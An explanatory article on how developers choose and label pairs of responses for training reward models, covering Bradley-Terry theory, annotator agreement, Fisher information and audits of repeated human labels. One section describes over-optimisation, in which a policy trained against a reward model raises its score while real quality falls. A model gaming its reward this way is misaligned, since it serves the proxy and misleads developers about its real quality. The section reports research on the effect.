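# Choosing comparisons for synthetic preference datasets in reward modelling

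## Reward models, comparisons and annotator agreement

A reward model takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number that stands in for human judgement of the response's quality. Developers of language models need this number because nobody can write a formula for a helpful answer, and asking a person to judge every response during training would be far too slow. They train the reward model on comparisons, each made up of a prompt, two responses and a label marking the better one. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert gives the core intuition for why this works, which is that people and AI models both find it far easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one.

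In early work, human annotators supplied the labels. A developer can now create a synthetic comparison by having a language model write the two responses to specification, assign the label, or do both. Because models can produce these comparisons in bulk, the developer has to decide which ones to include in the dataset.

A finished reward model is used mainly for reinforcement learning and best-of-N sampling. In reinforcement learning, the language model being trained (the policy) produces a response, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring responses more likely, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. Best-of-N sampling draws N responses to one prompt and keeps the one with the highest score, without changing the policy.

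*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced DPO, which trains the language model directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model. The trained model still defines an implicit reward, which Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024) write in *RewardBench* as β log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) plus a term that depends only on the prompt x. Here π is the trained model's probability for response y, π_ref is the starting model's, and β is a constant. The prompt term cancels between two responses to the same prompt. DPO experiments are therefore also relevant to the choice of comparisons, though with some caution, because Lambert and colleagues found that DPO models generalise poorly to the common preference test sets.

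### From comparisons to scores

The standard way to turn comparisons into scores is a statistical model that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. Lambert, in *Lecture 2*, of a course that accompanies the textbook, derives the training loss from it. Give each response a positive strength s, and let the chance that A beats B be A's share of the total strength. Then write each strength as e^r, so that the score r can be any number:

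P(A beats B) = s_A / (s_A + s_B) = e^(r_A) / (e^(r_A) + e^(r_B)) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The probability that one response is preferred to another depends only on the difference between their scores. Adding 100 to both scores doesn't change that probability, so a score of 3 is meaningful only relative to the score of another response to the same prompt. Lambert calls the model a useful approximation rather than a law of nature.

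To build the reward model, developers usually take an existing language model and attach a layer that outputs one number. They then adjust it to make the observed labels as probable as possible, which amounts to minimising, over all comparisons, the average of

loss = −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected) = log(1 + e^(r_rejected − r_chosen)).

Suppose a reward model gives response A a score of 1.5 and response B a score of 0.5. The difference is 1, so the predicted chance that A wins is σ(1) = 0.731. If the annotator chose A, the loss is −log 0.731 = 0.313, and a training step widens the gap a little. If the annotator chose B, which had a predicted chance of 0.269, the loss is −log 0.269 = 1.313, and training narrows the gap and eventually reverses the order of the scores.

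A hard label names one winner, and its loss keeps shrinking as the winner's score lead grows, from 0.049 at a difference of 3 to 0.007 at 5, however narrow the annotator's preference was. A soft label records a probability. If 80% of annotators prefer A, the loss is −0.8 log σ(d) − 0.2 log σ(−d), where d is A's score minus B's, and it reaches its minimum at d = log(0.8/0.2) = 1.39. Ten hard labels on the same pair, split eight to two in favour of A, give a combined loss with the same minimum point. Developers often discard information about the strength of preferences. Some early projects asked annotators to mark it on an eight-point scale and then, as Lambert notes, reduced the answer to a binary label for training. Llama 2's developers added a margin to the loss for strongly preferred responses, but the Llama 3 team dropped it after seeing diminishing improvements.

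### Pairing, labelling and keeping

People who build a preference dataset decide which prompts and responses to pair, who or what labels the pairs, and which labelled pairs to keep. A widely used dataset of human comparisons, from *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020), shows these decisions separately. It contains 64,832 comparisons between short summaries of Reddit posts, and about two thirds of the posts are about relationships.

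The OpenAI team paired summaries from the current policy, the initial policy, various baselines and the posters themselves, with no systematic plan. Hired annotators labelled the pairs on a nine-point confidence scale. Discarding low-confidence labels generally made the reward model less accurate, even though they were less useful for training than high-confidence ones. Excluding the annotators who agreed least with the researchers did not help either.

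The choice of pairs also determines which models' responses the reward model is trained on. Lambert reports a common assumption that on-policy responses make the best comparisons because different models write in different patterns. On-policy responses are sampled from the model that the reward model will later help to train, or at least from its close relatives.

The most direct way to make synthetic comparisons is to sample responses as usual and prompt a language model, called an AI judge, to pick the better one. Constitutional AI, in which the judge follows a set of written principles, was the earliest large-scale example, according to a chapter summary from the publisher Manning. According to the same summary, a rule of thumb is that human labels are noisier but less biased than synthetic ones.

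Developers can also generate the responses so that the winner is known beforehand. Lambert, in *Lecture 8*, gives the example of a request to describe the ocean in lowercase letters only. The developer prompts a model once with the lowercase instruction and once without it, and marks the response that obeys as the winner. A few lines of code can check whether a response is all lowercase. In mathematics, a correct solution beats an incorrect one. The label costs almost nothing, but the two responses may also differ in ways the developer did not intend. When Lambert tried this with a short poem about a goldfish, the version written without the constraint was also the worse poem.

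A developer can also sample several responses to one prompt, rate them all, and pair the best with the worst. The UltraFeedback dataset uses a looser version, which pairs the top-rated response with a randomly chosen lower-rated one. Alternatively, the developer can start from existing pairs and have a judge or a reward model relabel or filter them, for instance by deleting pairs with a small estimated gap (the difference between the scores that a model gives to the two responses). This last method changes only the labels and which pairs are kept, while the others also determine what text the reward model is trained on.

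### Vote share and agreement

When several people label the same pair, there are two natural ways to report the result, and mixing them up causes trouble. The vote share is the fraction of annotators who prefer the more popular response. Annotator agreement is how often two independent annotators give the same label. If a fraction p of annotators prefer one response, two of them both choose it with probability p² and both reject it with probability (1 − p)², so

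agreement = p² + (1 − p)².

If a share p = 80% of annotators prefer one response, two annotators chosen at random agree with probability p² + (1 − p)² = 0.64 + 0.04 = 68%. A majority vote of three annotators picks the more popular response with probability p³ + 3p²(1 − p) = 0.512 + 0.384 = 89.6%.

| Vote share | Two annotators agree | Majority of three picks the popular response | Three annotators are unanimous |
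|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 25% |
| 60% | 52% | 64.8% | 28% |
| 70% | 58% | 78.4% | 37% |
| 80% | 68% | 89.6% | 52% |
| 90% | 82% | 97.2% | 73% |
| 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Agreement between annotators rises slowly as a pair moves away from an even split. When 60% of annotators prefer one response, two chosen at random agree 52% of the time, compared with 50% for an even split. Extra votes also help least on the closest pairs. A few votes give a poor estimate of how divided annotators are on a pair. Three annotators will be unanimous on a quarter of the pairs that split the population evenly, so a dataset of "unanimous" pairs with three votes each will include many on which the population disagrees.

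In their work on Reddit summaries, Stiennon and colleagues found that researchers on the team agreed with one another on about 65% of the hardest pairs, which compared two highly random samples from the same reinforcement-learning policy. They agreed on about 80% of the easiest pairs, which compared a supervised model's sample with the human-written summary. The hired annotators agreed with one another on 72% of the training data. If every pair within a group had the same vote share, the majority's share of the vote would be about 77%, 89% and 83% for the three groups, respectively. A pair's difficulty depended heavily on where its two summaries came from, so the team influenced agreement by choosing which summaries to pair.

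Taking the most common label of three annotators raised their agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%, on the part of the data with enough repeated labels. Agreement of 72% would result if roughly 83% of annotators preferred the same response in every pair. A majority of three would then match one further annotator about 78% of the time, close to the observed 77%. If instead annotators were unanimous on 44% of pairs and evenly split on the rest, agreement would again average 72%, but majority voting would gain nothing. The observed gain therefore suggests that many pairs were moderately contested, provided that researchers and annotators vote alike. Even so, the team usually bought one label per pair, preferring more comparisons to more reliable labels.

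### Why annotators disagree

Low agreement has two causes. The responses may be about equally good, so that small things decide each annotator's choice, or the annotators may want different things.

*The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Gooding and Mansoor, 2023) compares two pairs of summaries from the Reddit dataset. In the first pair, which summarises a post about a road trip across the United States, both summaries ask whether to revisit childhood places or see new ones, the second at greater length. The 22 annotators split 11 to 11. The second pair summarises a post by someone who is dating a married man. One summary explains that he has separated from his wife but still lives with her, and that the writer's friends disapprove. The other omits the separation and garbles the part about the friends. All 22 annotators chose the clearer summary.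 Gooding and Mansoor attribute the contrast in agreement to the quality gap, the real difference in quality between two responses, which nobody observes directly. They then trained reward models on samples of this dataset selected by their level of agreement.

An even split can also come from two groups with firm, opposite preferences. Suppose half the annotators always want the shorter summary and half always want the fuller one. The vote on the road trip would still be even, but each annotator would give the same answer if asked again, and judging more carefully wouldn't make the two groups agree. A Bradley–Terry reward model gives each response one score, so it fits both kinds of even split with a score difference of zero. Lambert similarly complains that a single number has to represent helpfulness, honesty, tone, length and taste.

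The early summarisation work provides some evidence for each cause. When the researchers in the Reddit project discussed the comparisons with each other, their agreement rose to about 95%. Discussion evidently resolved much of their disagreement, though they were colleagues with a shared definition of a good summary, and discussion can also lead one person to defer to another. The earlier *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) reports choices among four responses, where random choices would agree 25% of the time. The researchers agreed with each other on about 60% of these choices, but with their hired annotators on only 46% for the Reddit summaries and 38% for a sentiment task. A gap this large suggests that the two groups judged by different standards or with different degrees of care. Repeated labels from many annotators are needed to say more about what disagreement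 consists of.

Researchers who simulate annotators have to choose how much the annotators disagree. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, cite human agreement of 60–75% and imitate it by flipping 25% of their labels. If each label is flipped independently at that rate, one response in every pair gets 75% of the votes on average, and two annotators agree 62.5% of the time, which is near the bottom of the cited range. To imitate 75% agreement, they would have had to flip about 15%. They also flip labels on easy and hard pairs at the same rate, whereas under the Bradley–Terry model unexpected labels are more common when the quality gap is small.

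### Accuracy tests and over-optimisation

The usual test of a reward model is its accuracy on held-out comparisons. Each item in RewardBench (Lambert et al.) pairs a verified better response with a worse one, which often has a specific defect such as a bug or a false statement. The reward model passes the item if it scores the better response higher, and random guessing gives 50% accuracy.

Lambert and colleagues built new items partly because older test sets use ordinary human labels, and they estimate that disagreement among annotators limits accuracy on those sets to 60–70%. The limit can be higher than the rate at which annotators agree. If 80% of annotators prefer one response in a pair, two annotators agree 68% of the time, but a reward model that always favours the more popular response matches a single annotator's label 80% of the time. With average agreement of 72%, the best possible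 accuracy is between 72% and 83%, depending on how vote shares vary across pairs.

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is harder than the original benchmark. Most of its prompts are unpublished and come from real users, and the reward model must pick the one correct response out of four, so guessing scores 25%. Models scored about 20 points lower on average than on the original, and the best model at publication reached 84.1%. Accuracy on the benchmark correlates well with results in best-of-N sampling. It predicts reinforcement learning results less well, because a high-scoring reward model can still work poorly if it was built from a different family of language model than the policy.

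Accuracy on a fixed test set also doesn't show what happens when a policy is optimised heavily against the reward model. In over-optimisation, the policy's score keeps rising while the real quality of its responses falls. Stiennon and colleagues found that human judges preferred summaries after light optimisation, but liked them less and less under heavy optimisation, until the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with human preference.

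Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the effect by using a large "gold" reward model in place of human labellers. They labelled 100,000 synthetic comparisons with it and trained smaller reward models on those labels. For best-of-N, the gold score followed d(α − βd), where α and β are fitted constants and d is the square root of the KL divergence, a measure of how far the response probabilities have moved from the starting model's. The score rises until d = α/(2β), then falls. More comparisons gave higher gold scores and less over-optimisation. With fewer than about 2,000, reward models of every size did little better than chance, which is relevant to small experiments, though the team noted that the threshold might be the same across model sizes only as an artefact of their setup.

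Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) find in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* that extra comparisons increase the achievable gain only modestly. They derive a law in which the gain grows as √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons and K the permitted KL divergence, and fit it to experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons. Where K is not the limit, going from 3,000 comparisons to 300,000 raises the gain by only about a quarter. But their theorem assumes that whoever picks the pairs knows nothing about the quality of the responses. A developer who selects pairs by agreement or estimated gap has some of this knowledge, so the theorem's limit on what M comparisons can achieve does not cover that case.

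## What theory says about the information in a comparison

Developers can use Fisher information, a standard statistical tool, to work out which pairs to choose. It measures how precisely a set of observations determines a model's unknown parameters. For a single comparison, it depends on how evenly annotators split and how much the two responses differ.

### The information in one label

Suppose that the reward is linear, meaning that a response's score is a weighted sum of measurable features such as its length, its politeness and the number of correct claims in it. Write w for the list of unknown weights and δ for the feature difference, which is response A's features minus response B's. The score gap is z = w·δ, and under the Bradley–Terry model A wins with probability p = σ(z). Let y be 1 if the annotator picks A and 0 if the annotator picks B. The log-probability of the label is y log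 p + (1 − y) log(1 − p), and its derivative with respect to w is

(y − p) δ.

The Fisher information is the variance of this derivative. Since y has variance p(1 − p),

I = p(1 − p) δδᵀ.

The outer product δδᵀ is a square table of the products of every pair of entries in δ. Information from independent comparisons adds up, and the inverse of the total approximates the covariance of the estimated weights. *Reviving The Classics* (Shen, Sun and Ton, 2025) uses this formula to choose pairs for reward models.

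If the feature difference is fixed, the information in a label depends only on p(1 − p), where p is the share of annotators who prefer one of the two responses. This value is 0.25 when annotators split evenly, 0.16 when 80% agree, and about 0.01 when 99% agree. One label on an evenly split pair is as informative as about 25 labels on a pair where 99% of annotators agree.

But the feature difference usually isn't fixed. Two nearly identical responses also split annotators evenly, and a label on them is nearly random. If the responses differ in only one feature, by an amount s that can vary, then z = ws and the information about w is s²p(1 − p). Multiplying by w² gives the information relative to the size of the weight, which is z²p(1 − p).

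| Score gap z | Vote share | p(1 − p) | Relative information z²p(1 − p) | Labels needed for a 10% standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 55% | 0.248 | 0.01 | 10,100 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.197 | 0.20 | 510 |
| 2.4 | 92% | 0.076 | 0.44 | 230 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 0.007 | 0.17 | 600 |
| 8 | 99.97% | 0.0003 | 0.02 | 4,700 |

The relative information peaks where z·tanh(z/2) = 2, which is at z ≈ 2.4, or a vote share of about 92%. Below the peak, the responses are too similar for the label to depend much on the weight. Far above it, the label is easy to predict before an annotator gives it. Shen and colleagues compare such pairs to a chess game between a world champion and a beginner, which reveals little about either player's ability. The peak is broad, so a developer doesn't need to hit 92% exactly. Any vote share between about 82% and 97% gives at least three quarters of the maximum.

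### How the best pair depends on the assumptions

The 92% figure applies to estimating how strongly a single feature affects the score. A reward model also has to learn how features trade off against each other, and other pairs are better for that.

Suppose accuracy and brevity each have a weight of 1. In one pair, response A is one unit more accurate than B but one unit less brief. The scores are equal and annotators split evenly, yet a label is highly informative about which feature matters more, though it gives no information about the sum of their weights. In another pair, A is one unit more accurate and one unit briefer, so the score gap is 2 and 88% of annotators prefer A. A label on this pair is informative about the sum of the weights but not about which feature matters more. Labelling each pair once therefore gives some information about both quantities, whereas labelling one pair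 twice leaves one of them undetermined.

An even split among annotators can therefore mean either that a pair is nearly useless or that it is among the most informative in the dataset. Annotator agreement alone can't distinguish these cases, so a developer also needs some measure of how much the responses differ.

D-optimal design is one way to take both into account. It picks the set of pairs whose total information matrix has the largest determinant, which shrinks the region of weights that remain plausible. In the example, the determinant is zero for two copies of one pair and 0.105 for one copy of each. Shen and colleagues tested the method with automated labels on prompts from two Anthropic datasets. D-optimal design gave better and more stable reward models than choosing only the pairs with the most even predicted split or only those with the largest estimated gap.

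The best choice of pairs depends on p, which in turn depends on the weights that the developer is trying to estimate. Statisticians call a design chosen for assumed values of the weights "locally optimal", as *The semi-algebraic geometry of saturated optimal designs for the Bradley-Terry model* (2019) explains. A common starting point is to assume that annotators are indifferent between all responses. *Optimal 2^K Paired Comparison Designs for Third-Order Interactions* (2019) states that the information matrix is then the same as in an ordinary linear model. Every pair has p = 0.5 under this assumption, so pairs with the widest feature differences are best. Avoiding pairs with an obvious winner makes sense only once the developer has a rough reward model.

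### Obvious pairs and the scale of the reward

Another weakness of hard labels on obvious pairs is that the Bradley–Terry loss can have no minimum at any finite weight. Suppose three pairs differ in one feature, by 3, 4 and 5 units, and the response with more of the feature wins each time. If w is the weight on that feature, the average loss is 0.024 at w = 1, 0.00095 at w = 2 and 0.00004 at w = 3, and it keeps falling towards zero as w grows.

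Statisticians call data separable when some choice of weights ranks every winner above its loser. Scaling those weights up always lowers the loss. The reward model ranks the responses identically with w = 1 and w = 3, but for a new pair that differs by half a unit, it predicts vote shares of 62% and 82% respectively. The three labels don't determine which prediction is right, so in practice the scale depends on the length of training and any penalty on large scores.

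We can add a fourth pair that differs by 1 unit, with a soft label recording that 80% of annotators prefer the response with more of the feature. The loss on this pair rises once w passes 1.39, and the total loss over all four pairs is lowest at about w = 1.6. Hard labels on close pairs have a similar effect if there are enough of them, because some annotators will pick the lower-scoring response, and each such label adds a large loss when w is large. A developer who keeps only unanimous pairs discards the labels that limit w.

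Soft labels have errors of their own. *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024) describes obtaining them by averaging several sampled votes or by computing a probability from a model's scores. An average of five votes on a pair with a true vote share of 80% has a standard error of 18 percentage points. Computing a probability from a model's scores takes little compute, but the result reproduces any overconfidence in the model.

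Whether the scale matters depends on how the developer uses the reward model. Best-of-N sampling needs only the correct order. In reinforcement learning, doubling every score has the same effect as halving the penalty for drifting from the starting model, so an inflated scale encourages over-optimisation unless the developer adjusts the penalty.

*Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-Based Large Language Model Alignment* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2025) proves a related result for neural networks trained on fixed embeddings, the lists of numbers with which a language model represents text. Under smoothness assumptions, the estimated score differences converge to the true ones as the number of comparisons grows. The bound on the error in a score difference contains the factor 1/(p(1 − p)), which grows quickly for lopsided pairs. Predicting 51% instead of 50% changes the implied score gap by 0.04,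 while predicting 98% instead of 99% changes it by 0.70. Sun, Shen and Ton conclude that developers should compare responses that are relatively close in reward.

### Repeated labels or new pairs

A developer with a fixed labelling budget can label each pair several times or label more pairs once each. *How many labelers do you have?* (Cheng, Asi and Duchi, 2022) provides most of the theory needed to compare these options. It analyses a linear classifier fitted to n items with m independent labels each. Bradley–Terry training is the same problem, with feature differences in place of features. If the logistic model is correct and the training uses every label, the variance of the estimated direction of w falls as 1/(nm). If the developer first replaces each item's m labels with their majority vote, the variance falls only as 1/(n√m).

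With 30,000 labels, we could label 30,000 pairs once each or 10,000 pairs three times each. We assume that every pair has the same vote share p and that the extra pairs in the larger dataset have feature differences as useful as the others. A majority of three picks the more popular response with probability ρ = 3p² − 2p³, and the information in the majority vote is (dρ/dz)² / (ρ(1 − ρ)), where dρ/dz = 6p²(1 − p)². The table gives the total information in each dataset, leaving out the feature differences.

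| Vote share | 30,000 pairs, one label each | 10,000 pairs, all three labels used | 10,000 pairs, majority of three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 7,500 | 7,500 | 5,625 |
| 80% | 4,800 | 4,800 | 2,532 |
| 90% | 2,700 | 2,700 | 868 |

Three labels on one pair are as informative as one label on each of three similar pairs, if the developer keeps all three. Reducing them to a majority vote loses a quarter of the information on evenly split pairs and two thirds on pairs that split 90/10. On the latter, the majority vote is slightly less informative than a single label because its outcome is more predictable. When the number of labels per pair, m, is large, the rates from Cheng and colleagues imply that majority voting at a fixed budget multiplies the variance by roughly √m.

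Majority voting also inflates the scale of the learned scores. At a vote share of 80%, a reward model trained on majority-of-three votes learns a score gap of 2.15 instead of 1.39. Cheng and colleagues show that the inflation grows as √m, where m is the number of voters, and that correcting it from the majority labels alone requires knowing m and how the votes depend on the score gap. Voting also removes dissenting labels, which makes the data more likely to be separable.

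Majority voting can still be useful if the logistic curve is wrong or annotators differ in how sharply they respond to quality. In those cases, extra labels on the same items eventually stop reducing the variance for a method that uses every label, but they keep reducing it for majority voting. If the rates hold, spending the same money on new items still reduces the variance faster under both methods.

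Cheng and colleagues checked their predictions on image labelling, with the set of images held fixed. On 108 photographs of two similar bird species, each with 39 labels, training on all the labels gave more accurate and better calibrated models than training on majority votes. On a set of 10,000 everyday images with about 50 labels each, the choice made little difference, since annotators were unanimous on more than 80% of the images. Training on all the labels again had the advantage when the team kept only the 441 images on which at most 90% of annotators agreed.

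The case for labelling new pairs rather than relabelling old ones is even stronger for synthetic responses, because new pairs cost little to generate and cover more kinds of text. The OpenAI summarisation team usually collected one label per pair, which is consistent with this. Repeated labels are justified when the developer needs the vote share itself, for instance to select pairs by agreement or to build a test set. Asking the same AI judge several times is a poor substitute for using several annotators, because the theory assumes independent answers and the judge's answers share the same errors.

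### Simulations of noise and pairing

Sun and colleagues also ran more than 12,000 simulated experiments, covering six language models, two Anthropic datasets, different amounts of label noise and several ways of pairing responses. An existing "golden" reward model stood in for the annotators. It labelled a pair correctly with probability σ(k × gap), where the gap is the difference between its scores for the two responses and k sets how reliable the simulated annotators are. Raising k from 0.5 to 10 cut the error rate from 38% to 5%. The team trained small reward models on the labels and measured the golden model's score for the response each one picked out of 500.

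A simpler alternative to the Bradley–Terry loss is to train a classifier to predict whether a response won or lost without seeing its opponent. In experiments comparing the two, the Bradley–Terry models did better when fewer than 10% of labels were wrong. The classifiers' performance fell less as errors increased, and they beat the Bradley–Terry models at every dataset size from 5,000 to 40,000 comparisons when k was 1. Human labels probably have an error rate above 10%, since the 72% agreement in the Reddit summaries implies that at least 17% of individual labels go against the majority.

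For each prompt, the team generated ten responses and paired either the two middle-ranked ones or the best with the worst. Training on the middle-ranked pairs often failed to produce a useful reward model, whereas training on the best-and-worst pairs worked well. Randomly chosen pairs had an average gap close to that of the middle-ranked pairs, which suggests that ordinary sampling produces many near-ties.

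This seems to contradict the same team's advice to compare responses that are close in reward. The z² term explains most of the disagreement, since the advice guards against very lopsided pairs, while the middle-ranked pairs are at the other end of the curve. Best-and-worst pairs also had fewer labelling errors in these simulations, because the error rate falls as the gap grows. The team points out that the developer must already have a reward model to find the best and worst responses. West-of-N, which builds synthetic comparisons this way, has its own theorem about how often the labels are correct.

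### Comparing responses to different prompts

Another way to widen the gaps is to compare responses to different prompts. The Bradley–Terry model doesn't require the two responses to share a prompt, and Sun and colleagues found that random cross-prompt pairs gave better reward models than random same-prompt pairs. The benefit was largest when the responses to each prompt were similar in quality. It mostly disappeared with best-and-worst pairs, though cross-prompt comparisons did no evident harm.

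*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024), a longer version of the same work, motivates this by calculating label quality. If score gaps within a prompt follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and k is 1, annotators label about 67.5% of pairs correctly. (The paper gives this figure for individual scores with a standard deviation of 1, but its formula gives about 73% for that case.) If average quality also varies between prompts by as much as quality varies within one, the standard deviation of the gap rises to 1.41 for cross-prompt pairs, and annotators label about 73% of them correctly.

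Cross-prompt pairs also provide information that same-prompt pairs can't. The labels depend only on score differences, so same-prompt data leave each prompt's overall score level undetermined, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) states formally. That level doesn't affect best-of-N sampling, so the improvement in the simulations probably came from wider gaps and more varied text.

Sun and colleagues did not test cross-prompt comparisons with human annotators, and it is less clear that the method would work with them. A golden reward model can score any response to any prompt, but a person may have no sensible answer when asked whether a limerick is better than an explanation of a tax rule. If the golden model learned from same-prompt pairs, as reward models usually do, its comparisons between prompts are also partly arbitrary.

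### Systematic errors and learned features

The noise in all these calculations is random, so it averages out. Aouad and colleagues simulated Bradley–Terry noise that changed 33.6% of 300,000 labels, and their scaling law still held. Their theorem for noisy labels guarantees the law only for larger datasets.

Real label errors follow patterns. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of an annotator who rewards confidence even when the answer is wrong. Suppose annotators add 0.5 to the score of the more confident response. A confident response that is really worse by 0.2 then leads by 0.3 and wins 57% of the votes, and taking the majority of three votes raises its chance of winning to 61%. A confident response that is worse by 2.4 still loses 87% of the votes. When the annotators or the AI judge have a known bias, this is a reason to prefer pairs with wider quality gaps than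 the Fisher calculation suggests.

But wider gaps don't remove the bias. In the linear model, more labels only make the estimate of the bonus for confidence more precise. Fisher information measures how well a dataset determines what the annotators reward, which may differ from what the developer wants. Correcting the difference requires labels from a more trustworthy source, and statistical methods can adjust biased AI labels using a small human-labelled sample.

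The Bradley–Terry model also assumes that labels are independent across pairs, with no effects from individual annotators. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists this among several assumptions that often fail in practice. If one AI judge labels a whole dataset, a bias in its judgments affects every pair, so summing the information as though the labels were independent overstates how much the developer has learned.

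Finally, training a language model as a reward model changes its internal features as well as the weights on them. The model therefore isn't linear in fixed features, and a pair that looks uninformative at the start may matter later. Shen and colleagues apply the linear formula to the last layer of a small network that reads fixed embeddings, and they acknowledge that this works only if the embeddings already contain the relevant information. For example, if the embeddings don't encode whether a claim is true, two responses that differ only in truth have a feature difference of zero, and the formula assigns that pair no information. A reward model whose features are also trained might learn to detect the false claim from such pairs.

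## What repeated human labels show about disagreement

People can disagree on a pair because the two responses are nearly equal in quality, because the annotators' tastes differ, or because someone was careless. Audits of datasets in which several people labelled the same pair give some idea of how common each cause is.

### What annotators disagree about

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined two datasets with repeated human labels. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs with four annotators each. HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs, and three to five annotators scored each response from 1 to 5. The paper treated the difference between an annotator's two scores as a preference. It called a pair diverging if annotators preferred different responses and at least one had more than a slight preference. This was true of 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs.

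One dissenting vote is weak evidence that a pair is contested. If 88% of people preferred the same response in every pair, four annotators would still disagree on 40% of pairs. A developer who deletes every pair with a dissenting vote therefore loses many that most people agree on.

Zhang and colleagues sorted the causes of divergence into ten categories, grouped into four classes. A pair can have several causes, so the percentages add up to more than 100.

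| Class | Category | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task underspecification | Underspecified prompt | 20% | 22% |
| Response style | Verbosity | 38% | 44% |
| Response style | Format | 20% | 32% |
| Response style | Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Response style | Complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Refusals | Safety | 16% | 0% |
| Refusals | Capabilities | 4% | 4% |
| Refusals | Complying or refusing | 5% | 4% |
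| Refusals | Two kinds of refusal | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | Hallucinations, degenerate outputs and mistakes | 14% | 24% |

The example of underspecification is the prompt "Pretend you are a postgresql server." One response describes the server's virtues, while the other prints a database command prompt and waits for input. The example of a style disagreement is a question about whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift, which one response answers in 356 words and the other in 53. In the refusal example, a user asks for ideas for a video game about overthrowing the US government, and only one response helps. The example of an error is a question about finding a generator of a mathematical group. One response recommends the Pollard rho algorithm and the other the Sieve of Eratosthenes, neither of which finds a generator by itself.

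Different causes of disagreement need different remedies. A developer can rewrite an underspecified prompt and send pairs with factual errors to a more careful annotator. If the developer drops pairs where annotators disagree about style, the reward model learns about length and format only from pairs where annotators share the same taste.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from individual tastes rather than annotator error. Their coding supports this only in part, because it identifies how the responses differ but not whether each person's preference is stable. Two people who disagree about the necklace answers may have firm views on length, or may each choose differently next week. Distinguishing these cases would require checking whether the same person keeps favouring short answers. The team also coded samples of only 50 to 100 pairs from each dataset, so a figure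 near 40% could easily be off by ten points.

Agreement also varies by topic. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) uses labels from three experts on each of 5,651 pairs of research reports. Any two experts agreed 71.4% of the time on average, and all three agreed on 57.8% of pairs. Agreement corrected for chance, where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect, was 0.50 for law and regulation but 0.35 for the arts. Applying one agreement threshold to the whole dataset would remove a larger share of the arts pairs than of the law pairs, which would change the mix of topics.

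### How reward models score contested pairs

Ideally, a reward model would give two responses similar scores when people disagree about which is better and very different scores when they agree. Zhang and colleagues tested whether reward models do this by training Bradley–Terry models on each dataset, once with the majority label for each pair and once with every annotator's label. The table shows the average vote share each model predicted for the response it scored higher.

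| Test pairs | MultiPref, majority labels | MultiPref, all labels | HelpSteer2, majority labels | HelpSteer2, all labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No annotator opposed the majority's choice | 0.786 | 0.669 | 0.751 | 0.718 |
| Most annotators called it a tie | 0.663 | 0.580 | 0.673 | 0.631 |
| Diverging | 0.798 | 0.663 | 0.722 | 0.678 |
| Diverging, with strong preferences both ways | 0.820 | 0.690 | 0.731 | 0.694 |

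The reward models were about as confident on diverging pairs as on pairs without opposition. Training on every label lowered their confidence, as the theory of majority voting predicts, but it did so on both kinds of pair. A prediction of 66% is reasonable for a pair that divides people but far too low for one on which nobody dissented. The models' inability to tell which pairs are contested is therefore a bigger problem than overconfidence.

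This matters for developers who plan to delete pairs with a small estimated gap. Zhang and colleagues tested how well a small gap identifies diverging pairs by measuring how often a randomly chosen diverging pair has a smaller gap than a randomly chosen high-agreement pair. Random guessing would score 0.5. Their Bradley–Terry models scored between 0.44 and 0.49, and two large public reward models scored 0.49 and 0.40. A filter on the estimated gap would therefore have missed most of the contested pairs or removed just as many uncontested ones.

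They then built a reward model that predicts a mean and a variance for each response's score. It learns to match the spread of annotators' labels, counting a score difference of less than 0.5 as a tie, 0.5 to 1.5 as a slight preference, and anything larger as a significant one. A pair looks contested when the variances are large relative to the difference in means. This method raised the detection score to 0.62 on MultiPref and 0.58 on HelpSteer2, with no loss of accuracy in predicting preferences. A developer could use it to flag pairs for a second opinion, but it is not reliable enough to replace repeated votes. An AI judge also failed to distinguish contested pairs from agreed ones, naming a winner on 74% of diverging MultiPref pairs and 73% of high-agreement ones.

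### Who does the labelling

Two crowdworkers and two screened experts labelled each MultiPref pair. *Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) compares the two groups. The two experts disagreed with each other on 50.1% of pairs, on a scale that allowed ties. Among the 2,885 pairs where the experts agreed with each other and so did the crowdworkers, the two groups still gave different labels on 23.6% and chose opposite winners on 9.2%.

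The reversals don't establish that experts and crowdworkers want different things. If, ignoring ties, 82% of experts and 82% of crowdworkers preferred the same response in every pair, two experts who agreed with each other and two crowdworkers who agreed with each other would still choose opposite winners about 9% of the time by chance. Whatever the cause, two matching votes are not enough to treat a label as settled.

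Jha also found that the groups' majority labels differed about as often when the two models were closely matched (48%) as when one was much better overall (51%), though these figures depend on a rule for breaking ties. Pairing a strong model with a weak one evidently doesn't guarantee a clear winner on every prompt. In the Reddit summaries, by contrast, agreement depended heavily on where the responses came from.

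Ranking the six models by expert labels or by crowd labels gave the same order. Jha conjectures that reward-model training is more sensitive to label disagreement, because it uses each pair's label separately. But training also averages over many pairs, so random label reversals partly cancel, though a consistent difference in what the two groups value would not.

### Dropping pairs with a near-zero average

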